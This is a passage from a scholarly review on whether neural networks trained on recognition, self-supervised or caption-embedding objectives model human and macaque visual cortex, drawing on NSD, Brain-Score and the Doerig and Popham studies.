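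Their reasoning is still the core of this view. An object produces very different images as its position, size and angle change, so a system that recognises it must respond in a way that makes its category easy to extract despite those changes. IT responds in this way. When Yamins and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the responses of IT neurons, it sorted objects about as accurately as people did, even when the objects varied a lot, while a classifier trained on V4 responses did much worse. A perfect model of IT would therefore have to be good at recognition. The view adds the converse, that among networks with a roughly brain-like architecture, those that become good at recognition will also come to resemble IT.

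The condition about architecture matters because Yamins and colleagues considered only convolutional networks, whose chain of stages loosely resembles the ventral stream. On their account, evolution and development shaped IT for recognition and V4 to supply what IT needs. If so, the middle layers of a good network should resemble V4 even without being trained to.

### The first tests

Yamins and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques viewed thousands of computer-made pictures. Each picture showed an object from one of eight categories, such as faces, chairs or planes, in a varying position, size and pose on an unrelated photographic background. The researchers then generated thousands of small networks with randomly drawn filters. The networks differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers (one to three) and the size of the region that each unit responds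 to.

Among 2,016 networks with random settings, accuracy at sorting the objects correlated at 0.55 with the share of IT variance the network explained. Among 2,043 networks from a search that adjusted the settings to improve accuracy, the correlation was 0.78. The most accurate of these predicted IT as well as networks from another search that optimised IT prediction directly. No single setting correlated with IT prediction nearly as strongly as accuracy, so a simple property like the size of the units' receptive fields cannot explain the result.

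Next, they built a deeper, four-layer network and chose its design for accuracy on a separate set of pictures with different objects, categories and backgrounds. The network matched the accuracy of the IT recordings. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below the top best matched V4, explaining 51.7%, against 34.1% for the best earlier model.

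IT responds to categories, so a network might predict it merely by separating them. Yamins and colleagues tested this with a hypothetical model that had perfect access to the category labels. It predicted IT better than chance but significantly less well than the network did, and it explained essentially nothing in V4. They concluded that neither accuracy nor a hierarchical architecture is enough on its own. But the network left about half of the explainable variance in each area unexplained, and the pictures were artificial composites, unlike the everyday scenes in NSD.

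The first major test in humans, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014), used RSA to compare 37 model representations with fMRI patterns from human IT and recordings from macaque IT. People had viewed 96 colour images, mostly of isolated objects, animals and faces, and the monkeys had viewed 92 of them. Most of the models came from neuroscience or older computer vision and had been trained without labels or not at all. One was AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs.

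In both species, IT grouped human and animal faces together and separated animate from inanimate things. The older models grouped the human faces, which were all frontal and looked much alike, but did not group them with the animal faces. AlexNet came closer to IT's grouping. The table gives Kendall's τ_A between the dissimilarity matrices, by brain area.

| | Human IT | LOC | FFA | PPA | Early visual cortex |
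|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise ceiling, lower to upper bound | 0.26–0.48 | 0.20–0.41 | 0.10–0.39 | 0.08–0.38 | 0.13–0.40 |
| 27 older models combined | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| AlexNet, layer 2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| AlexNet, layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| AlexNet, layer 8 (category scores) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| AlexNet, remixed and reweighted | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

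The match with human IT rose through the network and fell at the last layer, which holds only the scores for the 1,000 training categories. Layer 7 came just short of the ceiling's lower bound. To find out what was missing, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used 884 other images to build three new features from layer 7. These separated animate from inanimate things, faces from everything else, and bodies from everything else. The researchers then weighted these features and the eight layers to reproduce the human IT matrix, and tested the result on images left out of the fitting. This mixture (last row) scored well within the ceiling. The same procedure gave only 0.13 with the 27 older models, so flexible weighting alone cannot produce the match, which also depended on features that AlexNet had and the older models lacked.

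But the network did not have these features in the right proportions, and later work found the same. According to *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, fitting weights to the features of trained networks improved their alignment with human IT by 124%, and after fitting, the different architectures did equally well. Training on the task therefore seems to give networks the features that IT uses, but not the weight that IT gives each one.

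The table also shows that AlexNet's layers did not match the PPA at all. The images were mostly isolated objects, which may give a scene area little to distinguish, though the ceiling shows that participants' PPA patterns agreed with one another somewhat.

### Layers and areas

If recognition determines the intermediate steps as well as the result, early layers should match early visual areas, and late layers should match late ones. Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, tested this with brain scans of one person who had viewed 1,870 greyscale photographs. For each voxel in the occipital cortex, they found which of the eight layers of a classifier trained on ImageNet best predicted the voxel's responses. The average best layer was 1.8 for V1, 2.3 for V2, 3.0 for V4 and 4.9 for the LOC. Most of the voxels best predicted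 by the last three layers were further forward than the LOC.

They also ran the prediction in reverse, using brain responses to identify which of 120 photographs the person had been viewing. This worked 98% of the time with responses from V1 and V2, and 55% of the time with responses from V4 and the LOC. The wrong photographs chosen from V4 and LOC responses usually had similar content to the right one but a different layout. These areas apparently carry more information about what is in a picture and less about exactly how it looks, as the view predicts. But predictions of brain responses were better than chance for only 13% of the voxels, and their accuracy fell from 0.51 in V1 to 0.30 in the LOC, partly because of noise.

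Other data show the same order. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) found in a searchlight analysis that the low layers of a network trained on object recognition matched only the occipital lobe, while high layers matched regions further forward in both the dorsal and ventral streams. In macaques, *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports that V4 fits the first half of a classifier's layers better than the second half, while IT fits the second half better.

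Wen, Shi and colleagues (2018) used films instead of photographs in *Deep Residual Network Predicts Cortical Representation and Organization of Visual Features*. Three people watched natural videos in the scanner. Two provided 2.4 hours of training data each, and the third provided much more. Wen and colleagues predicted each voxel's response from the features of ResNet, a 50-layer classifier, and tested the model on a film not used for fitting. The average correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.43 for one person and 0.36 and 0.37 for the other two. Accuracy was about as high in the FFA and PPA as in V1 to V3, and ResNet did consistently better than the shallower AlexNet. As with still pictures, successive layers matched successive areas along both streams.

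Wen and colleagues also used the fitted model to predict the brain's responses to 64,000 photographs from 80 categories, and mapped the predicted response for each category. The predicted map for faces agreed with the face areas that an ordinary localiser had found. Across the whole visual cortex, the categories fell into three groups: living things, man-made objects and scenes. The success in the PPA contrasts with the zero in the RSA study, but the two are hard to compare because films contain many places, regression can pick out whichever features suit an area, and a film's content is correlated with its motion and other simple properties.

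The order of layers is only partial evidence of learning, because a hierarchical architecture would produce some of it whatever the training. Units in later layers respond to larger parts of the image, as neurons in later visual areas do. But training also matters. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, V4 matched a later layer than V1 in networks trained on most of the tasks, but the two areas matched the same layer in an untrained network and in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaw puzzles or locate vanishing points.

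Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, measured how closely the order of layers in 29 trained networks matched the order of human visual areas, by predicting brain activity from the networks and the networks' activity from the brain. Networks that recognized images more accurately matched less well. Their experiments suggested that architecture was the cause. The match was closest in networks with a single sequential path and units that combine information from wide parts of the image, whereas many newer networks have shortcuts and parallel branches.

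### Brain-Score

By 2018, dozens of classifiers were much more accurate than AlexNet, and the view implied that they should be better models of the brain. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) set up a common benchmark to check this. The benchmark averages three scores. Two are encoding scores for macaque V4 and IT, based on recordings of 88 neurons in V4 and 168 in IT. The animals saw 2,560 pictures of the kind Yamins and colleagues had used, each about 50 times. Instead of ridge regression, the benchmark uses partial least squares, which first condenses the network's features into 25 components that vary together with the neurons' responses.

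The third score is based on behaviour. Nearly 1,500 people saw pictures for a tenth of a second each and chose which of two objects they had seen. Schrimpf and colleagues compared which individual pictures were hard for people with which were hard for a network. A network that never made a mistake would not get a perfect score, because it would not share people's errors.

Networks that were better at ImageNet generally had higher Brain-Scores, as the view predicts, but the relationship became weak once accuracy passed 70%. The three top networks were DenseNet-169, CORnet-S and ResNet-101. CORnet-S was surprising because it is shallow, with loops that let its layers process an image repeatedly. NASNet and PNASNet, which had the highest ImageNet accuracy, predicted human behaviour considerably worse than the older ResNet-101. The benchmark has since added separate scores for V1 and V2, as *Perceptual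 misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* describes. The benchmark has made networks much easier to compare, but the neural part of the original version used data from only two monkeys and eight kinds of object, so small differences in rank probably meant little.

### From labels to other objectives

Training on labelled photographs is unlike ordinary visual experience. Children and monkeys are not told the names of a million pictures, and ImageNet's categories include 90 breeds of dog. If networks became brain-like only when trained on such labels, it would be hard to believe that brains develop by learning the same tasks.

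Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, therefore trained a version of AlexNet without labels. Their method resembles SimCLR, but it pulls five altered crops of each photograph towards their average and contrasts them with the 4,096 most recently processed images. The network is trained to tell each picture apart from every other, but categories still emerged because pictures of similar things tend to look alike. Labelling new pictures by their nearest neighbours in the embedding gave 37% accuracy across 1,000 categories, against 59% for the same architecture trained with labels and 3.5% for an untrained one.

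One study compared self-supervised and supervised networks with fMRI responses to two sets of objects, using veRSA, which combines encoding models and RSA. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the self-supervised networks matched the brain as well as or better than the supervised ones. The quality of the match depended heavily on the pictures. In the front part of the object-responsive cortex, the self-supervised networks accounted for 94% of the explainable variance for eight items shown at five orientations, but only 32% for 72 everyday inanimate objects. The supervised networks accounted for 87% and 28%. The first set included both animals and objects, and capturing that easy distinction can be enough to produce a high score. The second set required finer distinctions, which neither kind of network made as the brain does.

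This contradicts the conclusion in the title of Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's paper, that unsupervised models cannot explain IT. Part of the difference may come from the method, since veRSA, unlike plain RSA, reweights the features. But reweighting had not been enough for the older unsupervised models to explain IT, so the better explanation is probably that self-supervised learning had improved. Konkle and Alvarez also found that newer self-supervised networks with higher recognition accuracy did not match the brain any better, so recognition accuracy stopped being a good guide to alignment even among networks not trained for recognition.

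Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues (2021) asked whether different brain areas match different tasks. In *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks*, they compared 18 networks that had the same architecture, training images and learning procedure and differed only in the task. The tasks ranged from detecting edges, through estimating the three-dimensional layout of a room, to naming the type of scene. The brain data came from 16 people who viewed pictures of indoor scenes. The researchers predicted each area's dissimilarity matrix from those of a network's last two shared layers.

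Networks trained on edges and other two-dimensional, low-level properties matched the early areas best. Those trained on three-dimensional structure matched dorsal areas, and those trained on the meaning of scenes and objects matched ventral areas. However, both three-dimensional and semantic networks were among the best around the LOC and in two areas of the parahippocampal cortex, where the PPA lies. Together, the three best networks explained more than 60% of the explainable variance in nine of the 15 areas tested. But because the data were noisy, the raw R² ranged from only 0.014 to 0.27, with a median of 0.044. Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledged that an area may perform a related function that none of the 18 tasks captured.

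Prediction is another candidate objective. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual pathway* describes a network trained to predict the immediate future of its visual input. The network developed several response properties of macaque V1 and V2, and the sensitivity to overall motion found further along the dorsal stream.

As networks trained on more kinds of objectives are found to match the brain, the view becomes more biologically plausible but harder to test. It began as the specific hypothesis that learning to recognise objects shaped inferior temporal cortex, but it has broadened to learning any useful task on natural images, which almost any trained network would confirm. The broader view would still be wrong if networks trained on some objectives consistently matched high-level areas better than others in ways that the brain's own needs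 don't explain. Large matched comparisons of objectives now test for this.

### Face, body and scene areas

Many neuroscientists regard the face, body and place areas as specialised modules, perhaps built in because faces, bodies and places mattered so much to our ancestors. Some of the strongest evidence comes from brain damage, which can impair recognition of one category and spare others. The task-learning view is instead that a general-purpose system that learns to tell natural images apart will develop units that prefer faces or scenes, without anything built in for them.

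Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs with Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method that makes the embeddings of two altered versions of a picture agree while keeping the embedding's dimensions independent of one another. They then tested the trained network on the localiser pictures that NSD participants saw in the scanner. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or words. In an untrained network the figure was 14.6%, but those units had weaker preferences, which disappeared with a second set of test pictures, while the trained units' preferences remained.

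Prince and colleagues imitated brain damage by setting all the face-selective units to zero and measuring how much worse the network became at each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They did the same for the body, scene and word units. Each lesion harmed different categories. On average, the losses from two lesions were uncorrelated (0.02), and those from face and scene lesions were weakly negatively correlated (−0.21). A selective deficit can therefore arise without a module that evolution or a designer set aside for the category. The same units also predicted the responses of the corresponding human areas, under a strict readout that allowed only a few connections and no negative weights. General learning is thus enough to produce such units in a network, but the brain's areas may still have an innate starting point, which a network trained from random weights cannot test.

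Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, trained four networks from random weights to predict NSD responses, one each for the FFA, EBA, VWFA and RSC. On 1,000 held-out images, their accuracy was about 65% of the noise ceiling, no better than that of a network of similar depth trained on ImageNet, which had used brain data only to fit its readout. Training on object recognition therefore produced features that worked as well for predicting these areas as features learned from the brain responses. The brain-trained networks had an advantage only with new participants, for whom they needed fewer images. In the FFA and EBA, they did as well with 200 as the ImageNet network did with 500. The ImageNet network probably contains the features needed to predict these areas along with many others that the readout has to learn to ignore.

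Khosla and Wehbe next checked what each modelled voxel preferred by comparing the parts of new photographs that activated it with labels of what each pixel showed. The concepts that matched best were heads for the FFA, people for the EBA and signboards for the VWFA. The networks had not been given any categories, so this is strong evidence that the selectivity comes from the brain responses and not from the choice of localiser pictures. When they trained one network on voxels from the whole ventral stream, the only categories with many selective voxels were faces, bodies, text and food.

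They then removed every picture containing the preferred category from the training set, so that a network for the FFA, for example, never received a face. Most of the selectivity remained. Face voxels therefore seem to respond to visual patterns that are common in faces and less common in other things, which is the kind of selectivity a general-purpose learner would produce. The networks' features could also distinguish things they had not been trained to distinguish: individual faces for the FFA network, body poses for the EBA network, letters for the VWFA network, and room layouts for the RSC network. Fitting a network to an area thus gave it the matching ability, which a good model of IT must have if Yamins and colleagues are right.

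### Untrained networks

The main objection to this view is that learning may matter less than it seems, because networks with random weights also predict brain responses. In Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's comparison, a small untrained convolutional network scored 0.17 in early visual cortex, the same as AlexNet's best layer. Konkle and Alvarez found that untrained networks were competitive with trained ones in early visual cortex, and partly so in the next stage of object-responsive cortex. A convolutional network with random filters still preserves much of the information about where edges and contrasts are, and a regression with thousands of such features to choose from can usually find a combination that helps predict brain responses.

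Konkle and Alvarez found that almost all pictures produced nearly the same pattern of activity in their untrained networks, so the distances between them were close to zero before the encoding step. The small differences that remained were consistent with the brain data, and the encoding step amplified them. The choice of normalisation, a rescaling step between layers, also raised the untrained scores considerably.

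Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that they never claimed the task alone makes networks brain-like, since architecture was half of Yamins and colleagues' hypothesis. Training also matters most in the areas the debate is about. In the front part of the object-responsive cortex, both the supervised and the self-supervised networks clearly outperformed the untrained ones. In Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's human IT data, the untrained convolutional network scored 0.11 and AlexNet's best layer scored 0.24, but the two had different architectures, so training may not account for the whole gap.

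A high score in V1 is weak evidence that learning makes a network brain-like. In higher areas, the relevant measure is how much better a trained network scores than an untrained one with the same architecture and readout. Many of the founding studies did not report this gain. The gain also supports learning in general more than recognition in particular, because a self-supervised network trained without labels gained as much over the untrained network as a supervised classifier did.

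## The view that high-level visual cortex uses a format like that of language models

The task-learning view explains how a network or a brain might acquire its features, but not what the features in high-level areas describe. The usual answer has been objects, but a man feeding a horse and a man riding one are different scenes that contain the same objects. Doerig and colleagues argue that vision must also extract the setting, the positions of things and the interactions between them, and that neuroscientists had no single format for studying all of this together. They propose that the brain transforms visual input, over many stages, into a representation in a high-dimensional space, and that a language model's embedding of a written description of the scene approximates this representation.

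*Semantic scene descriptions as an objective of human vision* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the work, suggested that producing rich descriptions of scenes may be a central objective of the visual system. The 2025 paper mostly makes a weaker claim, that the embeddings match the brain's responses and offer a useful format for studying them. Nearly all the evidence bears on the weaker claim, because a good match with descriptions does not show what vision is for. Doerig and colleagues suggest that such a format would be useful because, if vision and hearing both ended in a shared, language-like space, other brain systems could easily combine information from the two.

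### Predicting the brain from captions, and captions from the brain

COCO supplies five captions for each NSD photograph, none written by the NSD participants. MPNet turns each caption into 768 numbers, and Doerig and colleagues averaged the five lists to even out differences between writers. Using a single caption gave qualitatively similar results.

They compared these embeddings with the brain by RSA and by regression. Comparing all 10,000 photographs at once would involve about 50 million pairs per participant, so for RSA they drew 100 photographs at random, compared their 4,950 pairs, repeated this with the remaining photographs until none were left, and averaged the results. When scoring whole regions, they divided each participant's score by that person's agreement with the other seven, so a corrected score of 1 means that the captions predict a person's similarity pattern as well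 as the other seven participants' patterns do.

Doerig and colleagues tested the regression on the 515 photographs that every participant saw three times. The regression map covered much the same higher visual areas as the RSA map. A regression fitted to one participant also predicted the responses of the others, so its weights reflect more than that person's individual differences.

The regression needs only an embedding as input, so it can predict the brain's response to a scene from a sentence alone, without a photograph. Doerig and colleagues wrote five sentences about people (such as "Man with a beard smiling at the camera"), five about places and five about food. They predicted the response to each sentence, averaged the responses within each group and subtracted one group's average from another's. The contrast between people and places picked out the face and body areas for people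 and two place areas, the PPA and OPA, for places. The contrast between food and people picked out regions that other researchers had already identified as food-selective. These results are more a check that the regression works than evidence for a language-like format, since any features that separate people from places should pass the same test. Doerig and colleagues also had no systematic way of choosing the sentences, and they did not correct these maps for the number of voxels tested, although they corrected their other maps.

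Doerig and colleagues also ran the mapping in reverse, predicting each of the embedding's 768 numbers from the activity of all voxels in the visual regions. They then searched 3.1 million captions from Google's Conceptual Captions collection for the one whose embedding was closest to the prediction. The chosen captions often described photographs well, even though the decoder had not been fitted to those photographs, and they were not just copies of the nearest caption in the training data. As a benchmark, they used the agreement between the embedding of one human caption and the average embedding of the other four for the same photograph.

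The 2022 paper argued from this result that the brain must already have done the complex nonlinear processing usually needed to produce a description from pixels, since a linear map from brain activity was enough. This is a reasonable argument that the information is present in an accessible form, but it does not show that the brain's format is the same as MPNet's, because a linear map can also link two quite different arrangements of the same information. The look-up also makes the output appear more precise than it is. Every sentence in the collection was written to describe a real picture, so a decoder that gets only the gist right will still return a fluent, detailed sentence.

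### What in a caption produces the match

The embeddings might match the brain only because they indicate which objects are present. To test this, Doerig and colleagues replaced the full captions with a series of poorer descriptions. They used RSA to compare each with the brain in early visual cortex and in the ventral, lateral and parietal parts of the higher visual system. They fitted no weights, so that descriptions with more dimensions would gain no advantage from fitting.

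The simplest description was a list of zeros and ones marking which of COCO's object categories a photograph contained. For the second, Doerig and colleagues averaged the word vectors of the category names for each photograph. These vectors came from fasttext and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur around it, so "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "fork". The third description was MPNet's embedding of the category names joined together. It matched the brain better than the zeros and ones in every region but the lateral one, and better than the word vectors, with one exception for fasttext in early visual cortex. But the full captions did much better than all three in every region. MPNet's format therefore helps a little even with a bare list of objects, but most of the gain comes from what the captions add to the list.

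Captions may only add more nouns, since they name places and the category labels don't. Doerig and colleagues therefore gave MPNet only the nouns of each caption, and separately only the verbs. The full caption again matched better than either in every region, except that nouns did about as well in early visual cortex. Adjectives, adverbs and prepositions on their own matched very poorly. In captions like these, words such as "on" and "under" add little that could predict a brain response.

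In the last control, Doerig and colleagues embedded every word of a caption separately, using MPNet, fasttext or GloVe, and averaged the results. The embedding of the whole caption matched brain activity better than each of these averages in all four regions. They concluded that the relations between a caption's words are an important part of the match.

When they scrambled the word order, however, the new embeddings correlated at 0.91 with the originals and matched the brain about as well. MPNet could still recover the meaning of "road a dirt car driving is a on". Syntax therefore does not explain the match. The two results are compatible, because a network can combine words that occur together without using their order. The words "dirt", "road", "car" and "driving" suggest the same scene in any order.

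This limits what the controls show about relations between objects, which were the main reason for preferring scene descriptions to lists. The 2022 paper suggested that the gain came from relationships expressed by verbs, prepositions and adjectives. Testing this would require pictures that show the same things in different relations, such as a boy chasing a dog and a dog chasing a boy. Everyday photographs rarely come in such pairs, and Doerig and colleagues note that scrambling might matter more for complex sentences.

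Another limit is that the version of MPNet used here had been tuned to give similar embeddings to different captions of the same scene, and the tuning data included COCO's captions. Doerig and colleagues regard this as helpful because it brings out the meaning that different observers agree on. But a network tuned on whole captions is likely to handle them better than a string of nouns or a single word, so some of the full caption's advantage over these controls may come from MPNet's training. The basic match does not depend on MPNet. The 2022 paper found a similar map with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, and the 2025 paper found no significant differences between MPNet and several other sentence encoders.

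### Which captions and which language models

All of those alternatives were sentence encoders, networks tuned to represent the meaning of a whole sentence. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, tested a wider range of models. They used 906 of the shared NSD photographs and responses from the face, body and place areas of all eight participants. Each photograph had a COCO caption and five more written by networks that describe images. Five text-only models embedded every caption. GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 were trained to predict the next word, and BERT to fill in missing words. Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding are recent sentence encoders.

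The sentence encoders did best in both regression and RSA. According to *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), this is likely because a network trained on similarity places descriptions of similar scenes close together in its output layer, whereas a network trained to predict the next word does not have to. The format that best matches high-level visual cortex therefore seems to be that of networks tuned to group sentences by meaning, rather than that of language models in general. However, Bavaresco and colleagues scored each voxel with whichever layer predicted it best, apparently on the same test images. This favours networks with more layers and may have widened the gap between the sentence encoders and the older, smaller models.

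COCO's captions did worst in the regressions. With Qwen3 Embedding, replacing them with the best machine-written captions raised the estimated correlation between predicted and measured responses from 0.34 to 0.37 in body areas, from 0.29 to 0.31 in face areas, and from 0.32 to 0.36 in place areas. The best machine-written captions averaged about 30 words, against 11 for COCO's. But length was not the only factor, because one set of 11-word machine captions did slightly better than COCO's. Bavaresco and colleagues suspect that the online workers who wrote COCO's captions were sometimes tired or careless. When the researchers averaged the embeddings of all five COCO captions, as Doerig and colleagues had, the difference disappeared.

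Bavaresco and colleagues embedded machine captions only with text-only models, to keep visual information out. But a network that had processed the photograph wrote the captions, so its choice of details may reflect what a vision network extracts from an image as well as what people would mention.

Caption embeddings predicted individual voxels almost as well as features from image networks did, and the two performed about equally well in RSA. Both accounted for less than half of the explainable variance in the brain's similarity patterns.

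In both sentence encoders, different layers also matched different areas best. In Qwen3 Embedding, the match peaked at layer 24 for face and body areas and at layer 31 for place areas. In KaLM Embedding, the peaks fell between layers 24 and 34 for face and body areas and at layer 46 for place areas. Layers that matched one group of areas well tended to match the other badly. If this holds up, no single layer of a language model has the format of high-level visual cortex as a whole, and "a language-like format" may refer to several formats.

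Bavaresco and colleagues also estimated each layer's intrinsic dimensionality, the number of independent dimensions its responses occupy. Earlier research had linked a peak in this number to the point where a language model starts to represent abstract grammar and meaning. In both encoders, the regression scores were highest just after the last such peak. This fits the idea that meaning drives the match, but the evidence is a correlation across the layers of two networks.

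### Networks trained to turn pictures into caption embeddings

A person has to look at a picture and write its caption before the caption can be embedded, so a caption embedding is not a model of vision. Doerig and colleagues therefore trained networks to predict MPNet's embedding of a picture's captions from its pixels. The networks have ten convolutional layers with recurrent connections (loops), some of which carry signals from later layers back to earlier ones. The training set was the 48,236 COCO photographs that remained after removing all of NSD's and a small validation set.

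For comparison, Doerig and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture, pictures and random starting weights to output COCO's category labels. They trained ten networks of each type and used RSA to compare the last layer before the output with the brain. The caption-trained networks matched better across a wide range of higher visual areas, and the result held in a repeat of the experiment with ResNet-50. These networks also matched the brain better than the MPNet embeddings they had learned to produce, despite having 512 features against MPNet's 768. The researchers attribute this to visual information that captions leave out, such as the positions of objects. On their interpretation, the visual system moves towards a language-like format but keeps some of the information from the eyes.

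They then froze the networks and trained linear readouts on them. Category labels were about as easy to read from the caption-trained networks as from the category-trained ones, but caption embeddings were harder to read from the category-trained networks. Learning to describe a scene therefore also provided the information needed to name its objects, which fits decades of evidence that categories matter in the ventral stream.

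The largest comparison was with 13 networks that earlier studies had found to predict visual responses well. They included supervised classifiers, a network trained on 914 million public images, two versions of CLIP and two self-supervised networks. The caption-trained networks scored higher than all 13 in the ventral, lateral and parietal regions, and the difference was statistically significant in 38 of the 39 comparisons. The exception was the comparison in one region with CORnet-S, a shallow recurrent network that had done well on Brain-Score. Since the caption-trained networks and the NSD participants both saw photographs from COCO, Doerig and colleagues checked whether this explained the advantage. Category-trained networks did no better when trained on COCO than on ecoset, another large photograph collection, so the shared source of photographs probably doesn't explain it.

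This is impressive for networks trained on so few pictures, but it leaves two doubts. The first is that the advantage may come from having a detailed training target, which need not come from language. Caption embeddings contain far more information per picture than a short list of categories. They capture degrees of similarity between scenes, while category labels treat two photographs of a person and a dog as identical. Doerig and colleagues themselves describe the embeddings as a richer training target. The second doubt is whether the text that MPNet learned from should count as part of the networks' training data, which they leave open.

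The other doubt is about the measure. Doerig and colleagues used the layer before the output for nearly all the networks, so some of the 13 might have scored higher with a layer chosen on separate images. Plain RSA also gives lower scores to networks that have the right features in the wrong proportions, as trained classifiers did when compared with human IT. Caption training may therefore help more by getting the proportions right than by adding features that other networks lack. That would still support the view, because the proportions are arguably part of what "format" means, but the networks would differ less than their scores suggest.

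The 2022 paper also reported that caption embeddings matched early visual cortex, even V1, better than category lists did, which is odd for a theory about high-level descriptions. Doerig and colleagues suggested that the brain computes a scene's meaning in later areas and sends it back to earlier ones. Their recurrent networks supported this idea, since they matched early visual cortex better than a version without recurrent connections did, while the two did equally well in high-level areas. A simpler explanation is that a scene's content is correlated with its low-level properties, as in Dupré la Tour and colleagues' film example. An image whose caption mentions a beach, for instance, probably has a horizon and a bright upper half.

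### Image-text models

Wang, Kay and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Incorporating natural language into vision models improves prediction and understanding* that captions usually mention what matters most to people in a picture, so CLIP's image network, which is trained with captions, should predict high-level visual cortex better than a network trained on labels.

In the published version of *Better models of human high-level visual cortex emerge from natural language supervision*, Wang, Kay and colleagues (2023) fitted voxelwise encoding models to NSD using features from CLIP's ResNet-50. These models explained up to 79% of the variance in held-out responses, but that is the maximum over voxels. No model could reach it in a typical NSD voxel, where the noise ceiling is about 36%. A more informative result is that CLIP predicted high-level areas substantially better than either a ResNet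 trained on ImageNet labels or the text-only model BERT.

CLIP also learned from far more pictures than ImageNet contains, and more varied ones. Wang and colleagues therefore compared networks that differed in architecture, dataset size and diversity, and split the explained variance between them. Architecture did not explain CLIP's advantage, and dataset size and diversity had smaller effects than language input. Part of the advantage came from representing scenes with people better. These comparisons suggest that language plays a role, but *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models*, which held architecture and dataset constant, reports mixed results.

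CLIP, which is trained on both images and text, does not always match the brain best. *Seeing Through the Brain* (2025), a paper on reconstructing images from brain scans, compared scans with caption embeddings from the language models T5 and LLaMA3, image embeddings from vision networks, and CLIP. The text-only embeddings matched best on all three of its measures. But BERT did worse than CLIP in Wang and colleagues' regressions, so whether text-only models match better than image-text models seems to depend on the measure and the language model.

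### The border between seeing and hearing about

Caption studies compare language with vision through a neural network, whereas *Investigating Relationships Between Semantic Representations in the Human Brain* (Popham, 2021) compares them within the brains of the same people. Eleven people watched silent film clips and, in a separate experiment, listened to autobiographical stories. If the visual and language systems are organised alike, their responses should match along the front edge of visual cortex. For example, where the visual side of the edge responds to places, the tissue just in front of it should respond to speech about places.

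Popham described the words for both films and stories with the same 985 numbers, which recorded how often a word occurs near each of 985 common words in a very large collection of text. For the stories, she used the numbers for each word as the speaker said it. For the films, an observer labelled the objects and actions in every second, online workers added descriptions, and Popham averaged the numbers for all the words. She then fitted one regression per voxel to the films and another to the stories, with separate features to account for motion in the films and speech sounds in the stories. Because both regressions used the same 985 numbers, she could compare their weights directly.

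Popham first found the expected pattern in the best-known areas. Film scenes of places activated the PPA, OPA and RSC, while mentions of places in the stories activated voxels just in front of them. The same shift appeared for bodies around the EBA and for faces around the FFA. Popham then searched the whole border. At each of thousands of points, she laid a window 25 millimetres long across the surface in every direction and measured whether a concept's weight in the film model fell along the window while its weight in the story model rose. To check that the two sides matched in meaning, and were not merely both active, she replaced one side's weights with those from other parts of the cortex and recomputed the measure.

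All eleven people showed significant shifts along almost the entire border. Popham developed the method on five of them and fixed it before analysing the other six, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the result. The two exceptions were the area near the air sinuses, where the scanner's signal was too weak to tell whether there was a shift, and words about mental states, which were represented only on the language side, perhaps because nobody had labelled thoughts and feelings in the films. The Gallant Lab's *Visual and linguistic semantic representations are aligned* (2021), a short summary of the published article, describes the two networks as smoothly joined into a single map.

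This evidence supports Doerig and colleagues' view, but only indirectly. The brain apparently divides up the world in similar ways when people see things and when they hear about them, and the two divisions line up where the visual and language systems meet. But the matching voxels are adjacent, and those on the visual side respond to films and not to stories, so the study does not show that visual areas themselves use the format of language. Popham's film model also relied only on verbal descriptions of the films, so it could detect only visual tuning that words capture.

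Popham suspects that direct connections carry information across the border, bypassing the anterior temporal lobe, which many researchers regard as the hub that combines meaning from all the senses. She cannot test this with her data, or tell from them whether the visual map shapes the language map during development. Mapping responses to stories in people blind from birth would help with the second question, because their language map near visual cortex should look different if vision normally organises it.

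### Silent captions

Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that the NSD participants may have silently captioned the pictures to help with the memory task. If so, caption embeddings might predict brain responses partly because the participants were producing captions. A dataset of similar size with a different task would help settle this, but none existed when they published. Macaque recordings avoid the problem because macaques don't caption what they see.

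*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people organise scenes in the same way when they read captions as when they see photographs. Sixty-three people, none of whom had been in the NSD scanner, arranged 100 NSD photographs on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. In a separate session at least a week apart, they arranged captions of the same photographs. In the averaged arrangements, the distances between pairs of photographs correlated at 0.781 with the distances between their captions. Correlations between individuals were much lower, averaging 0.161, and people agreed with one another less about the captions than about the photographs.

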